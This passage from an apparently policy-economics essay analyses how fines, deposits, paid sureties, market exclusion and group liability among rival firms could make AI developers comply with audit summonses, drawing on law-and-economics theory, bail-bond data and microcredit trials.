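A higher cap does not add deterrence, however, if the firm cannot pay the larger fine. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can lose only what they have. If A had only $500m, a $4bn fine would deter it no better than a $1.2bn fine. The remedy is to secure the money in advance, or to threaten A with a loss that does not depend on how much money it has.

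Shavell found that a negligence rule can make a firm take proper care to prevent accidents even when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. This is encouraging for audits, since A likewise owes nothing if it gives access to its model. To deter an open refusal, the fine and A's assets only need to each be larger than what A would gain by refusing, however much damage the model could do.

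This makes inability to pay a smaller problem for audits than for AI disasters. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, so court judgments above that value deter nothing. A developer with $40bn of turnover can probably pay $3bn, but a start-up may be unable to pay even the EU's €15m.

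If the chance of detection, p, is 0.1, the fine would have to exceed $30bn, or three-quarters of A's yearly turnover, to deter A from hiding a model. Becker noted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. An AI regulator cannot save money this way once the fine reaches its cap or the most the firm can pay. It has to raise p instead, for example by protecting whistleblowers or checking a developer's declared models against its computing records.

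In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) argue for separating the problem of defendants who are never caught from that of defendants who cannot pay. Economists used to treat the two as one problem. The distinction matters for audits because a large deposit makes it easier to collect from a poor developer but does not help anyone find a hidden model.

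A daily penalty can also be too low to deter refusal. The maximum of $1m a day in the U.S. House of Representatives bill comes to $365m a year, less than 1% of A's turnover. Even a developer that only just qualified as "very large" under the bill would have spent an average of $3.3bn a year on AI, about nine times the maximum annual penalty. If A earned its $3bn gain evenly over three years, it would make about $2.7m a day, so it would profit from every extra day of refusal. The injunction the bill provides for is a more serious threat, because a court can impose further penalties on a firm that disobeys it.

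### Other penalties for A alone

The simplest change is a higher cap. EU competition law already allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's turnover, which for A would be $4bn and enough to deter an open refusal. But the regulator has to choose a figure without knowing b, A's gain from hiding the model. Much of that gain depends on what the model can do, which only A knows. A legislature that wants to be safe must therefore set the cap well above its best guess of b, and firms will object that such a fine is out of proportion to a missed deadline.

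The cap on fines does not limit exclusion from the market. Suppose sales in the EU bring A $2.4bn in profit a year. The fine and one year's exclusion would together cost A $3.6bn, more than the $3bn it would gain by refusing to produce the model. But refusal would still pay if A expected the ban to last less than nine months, or if it put the chance of a full year's ban below three in four. A might well doubt that the regulator would impose a ban, since it would also cut off European customers who had done nothing wrong. A ban that ended when A produced the model would be easier to defend, but it would need a minimum term of more than nine months. Otherwise A could take the $3bn, pay the fine and produce the model a few months later.

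Exclusion also works on a start-up that has spent its money but hopes to sell something in future. It has little effect on a developer that uses its model only in-house. An emergency order under the American bill could suspend even internal use, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to set out the factual basis for the risk in writing. That would be hard to do without inspecting the model, so the power is weakest when the developer has denied access.

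A regulator could instead presume that a model it could not inspect breaks the rules. Suppose A would gain $3bn by refusing inspection, because an honest inspection would lead the regulator to restrict a profitable model. If the regulator restricts the model anyway when A refuses, the gain disappears and even a small fine is enough to deter refusal. Tax authorities similarly estimate the income of a person who files no return. The presumption would also discourage delay and partial access, since A would have to supply enough evidence to overturn it.

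It would deter A less if A were protecting trade secrets, which stay secret no matter what the regulator restricts. It would also be harsh on a developer whose government forbids it to admit the inspectors. And a regulator can presume nothing about a model it has never heard of. A law could ban the use of any undeclared model, but someone would still have to find the model, and the penalty would have to be far larger than the $10,000 a day the American bill sets for false information in a registration statement.

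A deposit lodged in advance, like medieval bail, makes the money easier to collect. Forfeiting a $2bn deposit on top of the fine would cost A $3.2bn in total, which is enough to deter refusal. But courts might well treat the forfeiture as a second fine, so a statute would have to authorise it separately from the cap.

The deposit could keep small developers out of the market. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that rules of this kind can exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. If the law required $2m in assets, it would shut out some owners who would have been willing to pay the $100,000. Similarly, a start-up that intends to comply with every summons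 would have to raise a deposit that it never expects to lose.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil favours for harm caused by AI, is poorly suited to deterring evasion of an audit. If an insurer paid the fine when A deliberately refused to produce its model, A would have less reason to comply. An insurer could help only if it made access to the model a condition of cover and A needed that cover to operate.

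A penalty on a named executive has to outweigh only that executive's share of the gain. Suppose the executive who decides whether to comply would receive $20m of A's $3bn gain through shares. A personal loss worth more than $20m would deter that executive from openly refusing, even if A's own fine stayed at $1.2bn. A could offset a personal fine by reimbursing the executive, but it could not serve a prison sentence on the executive's behalf. Imprisonment, as Becker stressed, is also expensive for everyone else, whereas a fine mostly transfers money between parties.

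Requiring a named executive to certify each year that A's list of models is complete might also help with detection, because the executive would have a reason to ask the staff what was missing. But a company could give the job to someone junior or keep the real decision-maker abroad.

The penalties that fall on the company can be compared in dollars. A's gain is $3bn in every row.

| Penalty on A | Expected loss if A openly refuses | Expected loss if A hides the model (p = 0.1) | Does it work if A has little money? |
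|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at the present cap | $1.2bn | $0.12bn | No |
| Fine of 10% of turnover | $4bn | $0.4bn | No |
| Present fine and one year's exclusion | $3.6bn | $0.36bn | Partly, if A has sales to lose |
| Present fine and a $2bn deposit | $3.2bn | $0.32bn | Yes, up to the deposit |

Three of the four penalties would stop a solvent A from refusing openly, but none would stop it from hiding a model. Even the 10% fine would deter hiding only if the chance of detection were above three in four. The case for holding A's peers liable therefore depends largely on whether they could discover hidden models that the regulator would miss, or on whether the legislature is unwilling to raise the penalties on A.

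### A surety who is paid for the risk

A professional surety, who charges a fee, falls somewhere between a deposit and a compulsory group. The United States has long used such sureties for criminal defendants. A defendant who cannot afford bail pays a bond dealer a non-refundable fee, usually about 10% of the bail according to Prison Policy Initiative's *All profit, no risk*, and the dealer guarantees the full amount. If the defendant fails to appear, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before losing the money.

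Critics of commercial bail, including a Supreme Court justice, have objected that the defendant has no financial reason to appear, since he loses the fee he paid the bond dealer either way. Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, reply that dealers give him other reasons. They take collateral, require some defendants to check in, and ask relatives to co-sign the bond, so a defendant's mother may lose her house if he runs. She is the closest modern equivalent of a member of his tithing, because she has something to lose and some influence over him.

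Helland and Tabarrok used records of felony cases filed between 1988 and 1996 in a sample of about 40 jurisdictions, chosen to represent the 75 most populous American counties. The raw figures favoured the bond dealers. In the table, "own recognizance" means release on a promise to return. A deposit bond requires the defendant to pay the court at most 10% of the bail, and a cash bond requires the full amount.

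| Form of release | Failed to appear | Of those, still missing after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 26% | 32% |
| Deposit bond | 21% | 33% |
| Cash bond | 20% | 40% |
| Commercial surety bond | 17% | 21% |

These groups differ in more than their bonds. Judges give easier release terms to people they expect to return, and dealers can turn away anyone who looks likely to flee. When courts had to release defendants solely to relieve overcrowded jails, without the usual selection by judges or dealers, 45% failed to appear.

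To make a fairer comparison, Helland and Tabarrok used each defendant's charge, criminal record, age, sex, county and any earlier failure to appear to estimate the chance of getting each form of release. They then compared defendants who had almost the same estimated chance but received different forms of release. Defendants with a commercial surety were 28% less likely to fail to appear than similar defendants released on their own recognizance. Among defendants who failed to appear, those with a commercial surety were 53% less likely to still be missing a year later.

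The comparison with cash bonds is more useful for AI audits. Defendants who had put up their own cash appeared in court about as reliably as those with a surety. But defendants who fled were 64% less likely to stay missing long-term if they had a surety, because the bail bond dealer had money at stake and went after them. By analogy, a large deposit from A might deter refusal about as well as a surety would, and the surety would be worth paying for only if it could help recover the model after A defaulted.

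Matching can only account for what the courts recorded, but a dealer may also notice that a client seems nervous or has a steady job. In one of several tests for such hidden differences, Helland and Tabarrok looked at people whom a court had released on their own recognizance and the police then arrested for something else. About 8% of those released on their own recognizance again became long-term fugitives from the first charge, compared with fewer than 2% of those who had a commercial surety the second time. They all started with the same form of release, which removes one source of bias, but the two groups had only 191 and 134 people, and someone still chose who got a surety the second time.

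In March 2010 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the data series, warned against using it to judge whether one form of release works better than another. The series does not record defendants' community ties, jobs or incomes, which could affect both the form of release and the decision to flee. The warning casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the finding about recapture, because a dealer with money at stake has an obvious reason to search harder than a police force with thousands of unserved warrants.

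Later research gives reason to doubt that small deposits make defendants more likely to appear in court. In 2018 Philadelphia's prosecutor stopped asking for cash bail for 25 types of offence. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, compared defendants facing those charges with others whom the change did not cover. The share released without any conditions rose by 11 percentage points, the share in jail before trial did not change, and there was no sign that more defendants missed court. But most of those affected would otherwise have paid $500 or less or accepted supervision, and bond dealers are uncommon in the city, so the study provides little evidence about large sums or sureties who pursue their clients. Some defendants also miss court because they forget or are ill, which are unlikely reasons for a company with $40bn in turnover to ignore a summons.

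Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that a Kentucky programme raised non-appearance by 3.3 percentage points by automatically releasing people arrested for minor offences without requiring bail. The programme also cut the time people spent in jail by 43%, so part of the increase may have come from more people being free to miss court.

A surety also has to expect the court to collect. Right on Crime (2026), a conservative campaign for criminal justice reform, reports that Texas counties probably enforce forfeitures inconsistently and that past investigations found millions of dollars in unpaid bonds. If an AI regulator let sureties negotiate to avoid paying, it would soon lose the benefit of requiring them.

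A bank or insurer that guaranteed A's duty to produce its model could copy much of what bond dealers do. It could charge more if A was secretive, demand collateral, and require A to deposit an encrypted copy of each declared model with a third party, which would release it to the inspectors if A defaulted. It could also refuse to deal with A, which would be a useful warning to the regulator.

The evidence on recapture comes from American bail bond dealers, who choose their clients, charge a fee and take collateral. They and their agents may also enter a fugitive's home without a warrant, arrest him and take him across state lines without extradition. Under a frankpledge rule, A's peers B, C, D and E would have none of these powers. They would have to answer for whichever developers the law put in their group, whereas even an insurance mutual, whose members cover one another's losses, can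 vet applicants. The evidence therefore supports hiring a surety for A far more than it supports making A's competitors serve as sureties.

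## How fining the whole group changes the evader's choice

When a regulator charges the full fine to every member of a group, A pays what it would have paid alone. It owes $1.2bn, the most the law allows, and still gains $3bn by refusing to produce its model. B, C, D and E together pay another $4.8bn. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) allows that an offender might give himself up to spare his family, but A is unlikely to feel that way about four rival companies. A group fine can therefore change A's choice only through what the other four do to protect themselves.

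In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that the law may punish group members whom nobody considers guilty because they are well placed to identify, watch and control the person who is, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to do so. The argument fails if the members know no more than the regulator and have no leverage over the evader. Dillbary and Miceli object in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) that most writing on collective liability focuses on benefits like these, with little on the harm of punishing innocent people.

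Economists worked out how joint liability changes behavior mainly by studying small loans to poor villagers who are liable for one another's debts. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) surveys the theories, in which joint liability may lead borrowers to choose safer partners, watch what their partners do, or press a reluctant partner to pay.

### What each kind of fine costs A and its peers

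The table shows what A and its peers lose if A openly refuses, and how much more A would have to lose before complying became the better choice.

| Kind of fine | A loses | Peers lose in total | Extra loss needed to make A comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1.2bn | nothing | $1.8bn |
| $1.2bn divided equally | $0.24bn | $0.96bn | $2.76bn |
| $1.2bn charged in full to each | $1.2bn | $4.8bn | $1.8bn |
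| Residual, $1.2bn in total | $1.2bn | nothing | $1.8bn |
| Residual, $3bn in total | $1.2bn | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |

Dividing the fine weakens deterrence. If A alone faced a $1.2bn fine, it would refuse only for a gain above $1.2bn, but if five firms split the fine equally, it would refuse for any gain above $240m. Dillbary and Miceli describe the same dilution in civil damages, where each of two defendants expects to pay half the loss and each of three expects to pay a third.

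A divided fine also leaves the peers little to bargain with. A gains $3bn by refusing, and the five firms together pay $1.2bn, so A could refund its peers' $960m and still come out $1.8bn ahead. If each member instead pays the full $1.2bn, the group loses $6bn, and all five firms would be better off if they could agree on terms for A to comply. Peers who can offer only money can persuade A to comply only if the total fine is larger than A's gain.

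When A can pay its own fine, residual liability affects its peers only if a statute sets the total penalty above A's cap. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes a similar rule for catastrophic damage caused by AI, under which other frontier developers would cover whatever the responsible firm could not pay, or whatever exceeded another threshold fixed in advance. With a total penalty of $3bn, the peers' combined loss would be exactly the $1.8bn needed to persuade A, so the penalty would be too small if A's gain were slightly larger.

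Friedman would set each firm's share according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, reports Levinson's point that group liability can act as insurance, with each member paying in proportion to the risk it adds. If nobody can measure that risk, the careful members subsidise the careless ones and everyone has less reason to take care. Computing power is a poor guide to whether a developer will obey a summons, though it may indicate fairly well how much damage the developer could do.

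### Choosing safer partners

Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, showed how joint liability can sort borrowers even when the lender knows nothing about them. His borrowers are villagers who have no collateral but know one another's chances of success. In the simplest version they form pairs. A borrower whose project fails pays nothing. A borrower whose project succeeds repays her own debt, r, plus a further sum, c, if her partner's project has failed. If her chance of success is p and her partner's is p′, she expects to pay

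p × [r + c(1 − p′)]

Every borrower wants a safer partner, but safe borrowers value one more, because a borrower pays c only when their own project succeeds and their partner's fails. Suppose c is $100 and two possible partners have success rates of 90% and 60%. Choosing the safer partner saves an average of $27 for a borrower who succeeds 90% of the time, but only $18 for one who succeeds 60% of the time. Risky borrowers therefore can't outbid safe ones for safe partners, so safe borrowers pair with each other, leaving risky borrowers to do the same.

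A successful borrower in a safe pair then expects to pay $10 towards her partner's debt, compared with $40 in a risky pair. Safe borrowers therefore get cheaper credit even though the bank offers everyone the same terms, and this brings back people that a single high interest rate had driven away.

If a regulator fines each of two developers $1.2bn when either evades, and charges the fine only once when both do, each developer's expected fine depends partly on its partner. For a developer that always complies, having a partner that complies 95% of the time instead of 60% would reduce the expected fine by $420m. For a developer with an even chance of evading, the same improvement would reduce it by only $210m, because half the time that developer would owe the fine anyway.

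If developers could choose their own groups, B, C, D and E would presumably join together and leave A out. A would then be a group of one, and its group fine would be an ordinary individual fine. The law could prevent this by barring developers from operating alone, much as medieval London required newcomers to find two guarantors. A would then have to persuade its peers to accept it, perhaps by lodging collateral with them or promising inspectors permanent access. If the regulator assigned developers to groups, as lords assigned villagers to tithings, developers would have no choice of partners.

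In Ghatak's model, borrowers also know whom they are choosing and have many possible partners. Neither assumption fits well in an industry with five large firms.

*Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, by Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, corrected a later version of the theory by showing that the joint payment cannot exceed the borrower's own debt. If it did, a successful borrower would rather repay her failed partner's loan and tell the bank that both had succeeded. Similarly, developer B might find it cheaper to help A pass off the wrong model as the right one than to pay $1.2bn for A's failure.

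### Watching one another

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) describes a borrower who chooses between a safe project and a risky one. The risky project pays more if it succeeds, and if it fails the borrower goes bankrupt and the bank bears the loss. The bank cannot see which project he has chosen, and the risky one becomes more tempting as the loan grows, so the bank can only keep the loan small.

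Stiglitz then has two neighbours guarantee part of each other's loans and decide together whether to undertake safe or risky projects. Suppose safe projects succeed nine times in ten and risky ones six times in ten. A neighbour whose own project succeeds has to pay part of the other's loan one time in ten if both choose safe projects, and four times in ten if both choose risky ones. The guarantee makes the safe choice more attractive to the pair, so the bank can lend them more.

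Stiglitz proved that the borrowers gain from this arrangement when each guarantees only a small amount. They take on extra risk but receive larger loans in return. Under a compulsory group fine, developers B to E would take on a large risk, up to 3% of their turnover, and receive nothing in return.

His villagers also learn about each other's projects simply by living nearby, and they can force a cheating neighbour to stop, because the bank takes over the project once someone reports him. Developers cannot easily see what happens inside each other's firms, and if B reported A, the inspectors still would not have A's model.

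Stiglitz also warns that in a large group, each member would prefer that someone else do the watching and incur the ill will of reporting a neighbour. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which inspired much of this theory, used groups of about five. Stiglitz cites a default rate of about 2% for the bank, compared with 60–70% for some other lenders, but the bank also differed from them in several other ways.

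Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, shows how a lender could use this local knowledge to save on inspections. A group applies for loans together, and the lender interviews one member chosen at random. Everyone gets a loan if that member is a good risk, and nobody does otherwise. Members therefore have a reason to keep bad risks out, and the lender pays for only one interview.

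A borrower with a bad project might bribe the others to let him into the group. In Varian's model, each loan is worth 1, a good project turns it into V, and a bad project produces nothing. This borrower can offer the others his whole loan, since he has no productive use for it. They turn him down only if a good project more than doubles the money (V > 2).

Varian found that the bank could relax this condition by lending to members one at a time and stopping if an earlier borrower failed. By his formula, four good borrowers would then refuse the bribe if V exceeded about 1.33. An AI regulator could copy this by approving the developers' new models in turn and pausing the queue when a member failed an inspection. Members would risk losing an approval instead of paying a fine, so the cap on fines would not limit the penalty. But a pause would also hurt customers waiting for the other developers'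 models.

Peer monitoring is useful only for failures that the regulator would otherwise miss, such as a hidden model. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, A's expected fine is $120m. Fining every member in full adds an expected $480m across A's peers, but the $600m total is still far below A's $3bn gain. The total expected fine exceeds $3bn only when the chance of discovery is above one half.

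Peers could raise that chance by reporting what they knew, but a peer that reported A would also trigger its own fine unless the law excused it.

### Pressing a reluctant member

A borrower who can repay may decide not to. Besley and Coate (1995) studied this case as a game between two borrowers in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* and found that joint liability could raise or lower repayment.

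Suppose two borrowers each owe $100, and the bank can punish a defaulter by cutting off future credit. One has done well and would lose $150 if cut off, while the other has done badly and would lose only $50. With separate loans, the successful borrower repays and the other defaults, so the bank recovers $100.

With a joint loan, the bank punishes both borrowers unless it receives the full $200. The successful borrower must now pay $200 to avoid a $150 punishment, so she defaults too and the bank recovers nothing. If the punishment cost her $250 instead, she would pay both debts and the bank would recover everything.

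Neighbours can change this outcome by punishing a defaulter. If his neighbour's punishment would cost the second borrower another $60, defaulting would cost him $110 in total, so he repays his $100. *Group lending under dynamic incentives as a borrower discipline device* (2000) summarises Besley and Coate's condition: group lending can do better than individual lending if the threat of social penalties is credible and severe enough.

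B can repay A's loan but cannot produce A's model for an audit. Audits therefore have no direct counterpart to the helpful outcome in lending, where a successful partner repays both loans. B and the other peers have to change A's decision by making refusal cost A another $1.8bn.

Developers have several possible kinds of leverage over one another. The estimates below are rough judgements for the example.

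| Leverage | What peers could do | Could it cost A $1.8bn? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Stop renting computers to A | Possibly, if A depends on one peer and cannot switch quickly |
| Shared services | Exclude A from joint testing or warnings about cyberattacks | Unlikely, since A can afford its own |
| Membership benefits | Withdraw mutual insurance or shared safety tools | Only if A cannot operate without them |
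| Licences | Expel A from a group that every developer must belong to | Yes, if expulsion closes a large market for long enough |

Some AI developers also run cloud businesses, so threatening to cut off computing is the most realistic way for one developer to put private pressure on another. Suppose A rents computers from B and would lose $200m of profit a month without them. B would have to withhold them for nine months to cost A $1.8bn. If B lost $100m a month in rent, it would give up $900m to avoid a $1.2bn fine, which might be worthwhile. But A could find another supplier within nine months, and B's contract might not allow it to cut A off. C, D and E may have nothing that A needs.

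Friedman suggests that shared liability would encourage developers to form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done, and to share tools for making AI systems behave as intended. Members would then have something to lose if their peers cut them off. However, taking safety tools away from a developer that is already avoiding inspection could make its models more dangerous, worsening the problem the audit was meant to find.

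Expulsion from a compulsory group is more powerful, because it could harm A as much as a ban from the market. But this power would come from the law, and the regulator could suspend A's licence itself without fining anybody else. Involving the peers would help only if they could judge A's excuses better than the regulator could.

Peers could also make it cheaper for A to comply. Varian argued that an employer should prefer a monitor who makes the right action a dollar cheaper to one who makes the wrong action a dollar more expensive, because the first also makes the worker more willing to take the job. Developers could build a secure facility where inspectors could examine a model without carrying away trade secrets. If $1bn of A's $3bn gain came from protecting its secrets, a facility that protected them would reduce the extra loss needed to make A comply from $1.8bn to $800m.

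Timing affects whether A believes a threat. Before the deadline, B can still avoid the fine by changing A's mind. After B has paid, it has no financial reason to keep withholding computers from a good customer. A refundable fine, like the one in Hoveden's rules on murder, would give B a reason to continue. If the regulator promised to return the peers' $4.8bn on condition that A produced the model within a year, the peers could gain from keeping up the pressure all year.

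### The same $6bn charged to A alone

A group fine of $1.2bn on each of five developers takes $6bn from the industry. If the regulator could fine A the whole $6bn, refusal would cost A twice what it gained, so A would comply without anyone watching it, threatening it or renting it computers. Comparing a $6bn group fine with a $1.2bn individual fine therefore overstates the value of group liability, because much of the difference may come from the extra $4.8bn in fines.

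Miceli and Segerson compared group and individual fines in a formal model where the authorities know that one member of a group is guilty, but not which one. The authorities can fine everyone, or choose one suspect and fine only that person. Both methods carry a social cost whenever an innocent person pays. If the authorities choose the suspect at random from a group of n, the best fine for that suspect is n times the best fine per member when everyone is fined. For five developers, a $6bn fine on one chosen at random deters as well as $1.2bn on each, and the two methods have equal social value.

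Individual punishment deters better than group punishment once the authorities can identify the culprit more reliably than by chance. An open refusal is an extreme case because the regulator knows from the start that A is responsible. Fining B, C, D and E as well gives the regulator no new information and penalizes four innocent firms.

Miceli and Segerson found one setting in which group punishment could be better. When the aim is to punish the offender fairly for a past offence, and the authorities have little ability to find him, punishing everyone ensures that he is punished. They think this helps to explain why collective punishment was common in ancient societies, which valued retribution and had no police. An audit fine is meant to get the model inspected, so this argument gives little support to fining the whole group.

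A binding cap is a better reason to consider a group fine, but not a sufficient one. Dillbary and Miceli imagine 200 protesters, one of whom has broken a $500 window. Fining each protester $500 gives the culprit the same expected penalty as fining one protester, chosen at random, $100,000. If nobody can pay more than $2,000, the authorities can fine fifty of them $2,000 each. But if nobody can pay more than $400, even fining all 200 is not enough, because the culprit loses only $400. A is in the same position, with a $1.2bn cap and a $3bn gain. A capped group fine could stop A from refusing only through peer monitoring and pressure, which their model deliberately leaves out.

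A legislature would also have to explain why it would take 3% of turnover from each of four innocent firms rather than 15% from the guilty one. It might answer that no single firm can safely bear more than 3%. That is a reason to spread the fine, but it is unlikely to reassure the innocent firms.

There is a simpler reason to fine the group when an evader can't pay, since its peers might be the only other firms with both money at stake and some influence over it. But fining the group would be worth considering only if the evader could neither lodge a deposit nor find a paid surety.

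The remaining reason is that peers may know something the regulator doesn't, or be able to do something it can't. Miceli and Segerson consider a group that is more likely to hand over the offender when the group fine is larger. This strengthens the case for group punishment, but individual punishment is still better if the regulator's own investigations are accurate enough. The group must also supply evidence, because otherwise its members have a reason to name a firm, but not necessarily the guilty one.

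Suppose the regulator finds traces of a hidden model and cannot tell which of the five developers trained it. Miceli describes a proposal by the legal scholar Saul Levmore for getting the culprit to confess in cases like this. If the harm is $500, a court threatens to fine every suspect $600 unless the culprit confesses and pays the $500, so the culprit saves $100 by confessing. Levmore doubted that offenders would believe the threat, since society might not tolerate such penalties on innocent people.

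For A, confessing would also mean producing the model and losing its $3bn gain. A would therefore confess only if the fine for staying silent exceeded the fine for confessing by more than $3bn, which the $1.2bn cap makes impossible. The scheme might work on a developer that had already collected most of its gain and so had little left to lose by confessing.

### How one refusal can lead to others

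Besley and Coate's successful borrower would have repaid her own loan, but she defaulted once she also had to cover her partner's. A group fine can spread disobedience in a similar way. Suppose the regulator also summons B, which would gain $1bn by refusing. Under individual liability B complies, because the $1.2bn fine is larger than its gain. If the law charges each member once for any failure in the group, B owes $1.2bn as soon as A refuses. Refusing then adds nothing to B's fine, so B refuses too and keeps the $1bn. C, D and E would also refuse if they were summoned and had anything to gain.

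B would refuse even without being certain that A will. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will refuse, its expected fine is $600m if it complies and $1.2bn if it refuses. Refusing adds only $600m to the expected fine, less than B's $1bn gain. B would comply only if it put the chance of A's refusal below one in six. A rumour that A was planning to refuse could be enough to make B refuse as well.

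The regulator could avoid this by fining each failure separately, but only if the cap also applied to each failure separately. If the cap limits B's total fines to 3% of turnover, a $1.2bn fine for A's refusal uses it up. To deter B from refusing too, the regulator would have to reserve more than $1bn of the cap for B's own refusal, leaving less than $200m to fine B for A's. If the same limit applied to all four peers, together they would owe less than $800m for A's refusal. They would not pay A $1.8bn to avoid that, so they would need a much cheaper way to put pressure on A.

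A separate cap for each failure does not ensure that a poor member can still be deterred. If E has only $1bn and already owes $1.2bn for A's failure, a further fine cannot take anything more from it. The group fine would then have made a solvent developer as hard to deter as the start-up that has spent its money.

### What A could charge for complying

If the peers have no other leverage, they can offer A money. A needs at least $1.8bn to give up its $3bn gain, since complying also saves it the $1.2bn fine. The peers would pay up to $4.8bn, the total of their own fines. A could demand between $1.8bn and $4.8bn to comply, or between $450m and $1.2bn from each peer if they shared the cost equally.

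A would obey the summons, but its peers would have paid it for threatening not to. At the top of the range, A would receive $4.8bn, which is $3bn more than it would have kept by refusing and paying its fine. Such payments could encourage developers to build models that they had a reason to hide. A might also exaggerate its gain from refusing. If the gain were only $1bn, A would comply without being paid, but it could claim that the gain was $3bn. Its peers could not check the figure, and each would risk $1.2bn by refusing to pay.

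The peers might also fail to agree on who should pay. None of them would spend $1.8bn alone to avoid a $1.2bn fine. Any two would each save money by paying $900m, but the other two would then avoid the fine without paying anything. If all four waited for someone else to pay, A would refuse and each would lose $1.2bn. Competition among the five firms would make agreement harder.

A smaller penalty on the peers would limit what A could demand. If the law used residual liability with a total penalty of $4bn, the peers would owe $2.8bn and A could ask for between $1.8bn and $2.8bn. But the regulator would have to know A's gain to set the penalty this precisely. If A's gain were $4.5bn, A would want at least $3.3bn to comply, and the peers would rather pay the $2.8bn in fines.

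A law could forbid the payments, though A might disguise one as a generous licence fee or cheap computing. If the ban worked, the group fine would change A's choice only if the peers could make A lose $1.8bn in some other lawful way.

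## Trials and experiments that compared group with individual liability

No country appears to have tried a group fine on AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from microcredit, the lending of small sums to poor people, and from laboratory games that strangers play for a few dollars. Microcredit lenders have changed the liability rule for thousands of borrowers, sometimes assigning it at random. Random assignment matters because a bank that chooses where to use group liability may require it in the villages it trusts least. Comparing default rates would then make group liability look worse than it is.

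### Removing group liability in the Philippines

For *Group versus individual liability* (2014), Giné and Karlan worked with Green Bank, a rural bank in the Philippines that lent to women with small businesses. A lending centre usually started with 15 to 30 women from one community, divided into groups of five. If a woman missed a payment, her group owed it first, and the rest of the centre owed whatever the group could not pay. First loans were 1,000 to 5,000 pesos (roughly $20 to $90), and the women repaid them at weekly meetings.

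Between August 2004 and May 2005 the bank converted 80 randomly chosen centres on the island of Leyte to individual liability and kept 89 under group liability. Some groups clapped when they heard about the change. Both kinds of centre kept the same interest rate and the weekly meetings, where women paid in front of one another. The original members had joined without knowing that the rule would change, so any difference between those in converted and unconverted centres had to come from how they behaved afterwards.

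Over nearly three years, the switch to individual liability made no measurable difference to how much the original members repaid. On average, 0.2% of a loan was overdue when it ended, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of individual liability ran from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.1. Borrowers still owed something thirty days later on 3.1% of loans, and the trial estimated the effect on that share less precisely. The results table shows a rise of 1.1 points under individual liability, plus or minus 2.2, which is consistent with a doubling, although the paper's text prints the same estimate with a minus sign.

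A missed payment resembles an open refusal to produce a model, because the bank knows at once who has not paid. For such failures, the Leyte result gives little reason to think that fining B, C, D and E would add much to a fine on A. But Green Bank's group rule was fairly mild, because the bank already gave new loans to women in good standing while others in their group were in default, as did every other joint-liability lender that Giné and Karlan knew of. A regulator that collected $1.2bn from each peer would apply a far harsher rule than the one Green Bank dropped.

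Group liability made the women watch one another. In November 2005 Giné and Karlan asked members how many payments particular colleagues had missed in the past three months. Newer members were wrong by about 0.65 of a payment on average, and the error was about 0.26 larger in the centres converted to individual liability. Members of the converted centres were also worse at predicting who would fall behind. The bank had little use for this knowledge because it kept the payment records itself. Such knowledge would be more useful to a regulator looking for a hidden model, but the women saw one another pay at weekly meetings, and developers have no similar way to observe one another.

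One finding from Leyte is more encouraging for joint liability among rivals. After the switch to individual liability, women with few relatives, childhood friends, customers or other ties in their centre fell behind more than similar women who were still jointly liable. Giné and Karlan suggest that women with few ties had less to lose from the shame of default. If so, a formal rule matters most where friendship and reputation are weak, which describes competing firms better than villages. The finding is fragile because it did not hold for the questions that measured trust.

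The Leyte women had also chosen one another under group liability, which might have kept out bad credit risks before the trial began. Green Bank therefore ran another trial in 124 new villages, randomly assigning each to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Across the trial, 6.8% of loans were still overdue 30 days after the due date. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower under individual liability than under group liability, but the difference could be due to chance.

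The bank's loan officers complicated this comparison. They opened centres in 27 of the 43 villages assigned to group liability, 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability and 18 of the 40 assigned to the mixed rule. Some were unwilling to lend in certain places without guarantors. If they avoided risky villages only when there were no guarantors, individual liability would look safer than it was. Officers also spent about 90 more minutes a week collecting payments at each individual-liability centre, which may have replaced some of the peer pressure. A regulator would similarly have to compare the cost of a group fine with the cost of more inspectors.

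Lending centres on Leyte that converted from group to individual liability had, on average, almost three more active borrowers than those that kept group liability, and their new members reported less trouble repaying. Careful borrowers seem to have stayed away when they were liable for other people's loans. A careful AI developer could avoid a compulsory group only by leaving the country's market.

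### Why the results from Mongolia and India differ

*The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial of group and individual loans for poor women in rural Mongolia. The trial covered 1,148 women in 2008 and 2009, according to *Group Lending versus Individual Lending in Mongolia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. As in the Philippines, Attanasio and colleagues found no difference in repayment between the two types of loan.

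However, the Mongolian lender changed more than the liability rule. Giné and Karlan point out that individual borrowers also had to pledge collateral and made their repayments at a branch instead of a group meeting. Collateral may have secured their loans as guarantors did for the groups. Of the lending trials, this one comes closest to the choice between taking a deposit from A and fining its peers. The equal repayment rates suggest that a deposit can replace a group when the failure is visible, but the trial cannot show how well individual loans would have worked without collateral.

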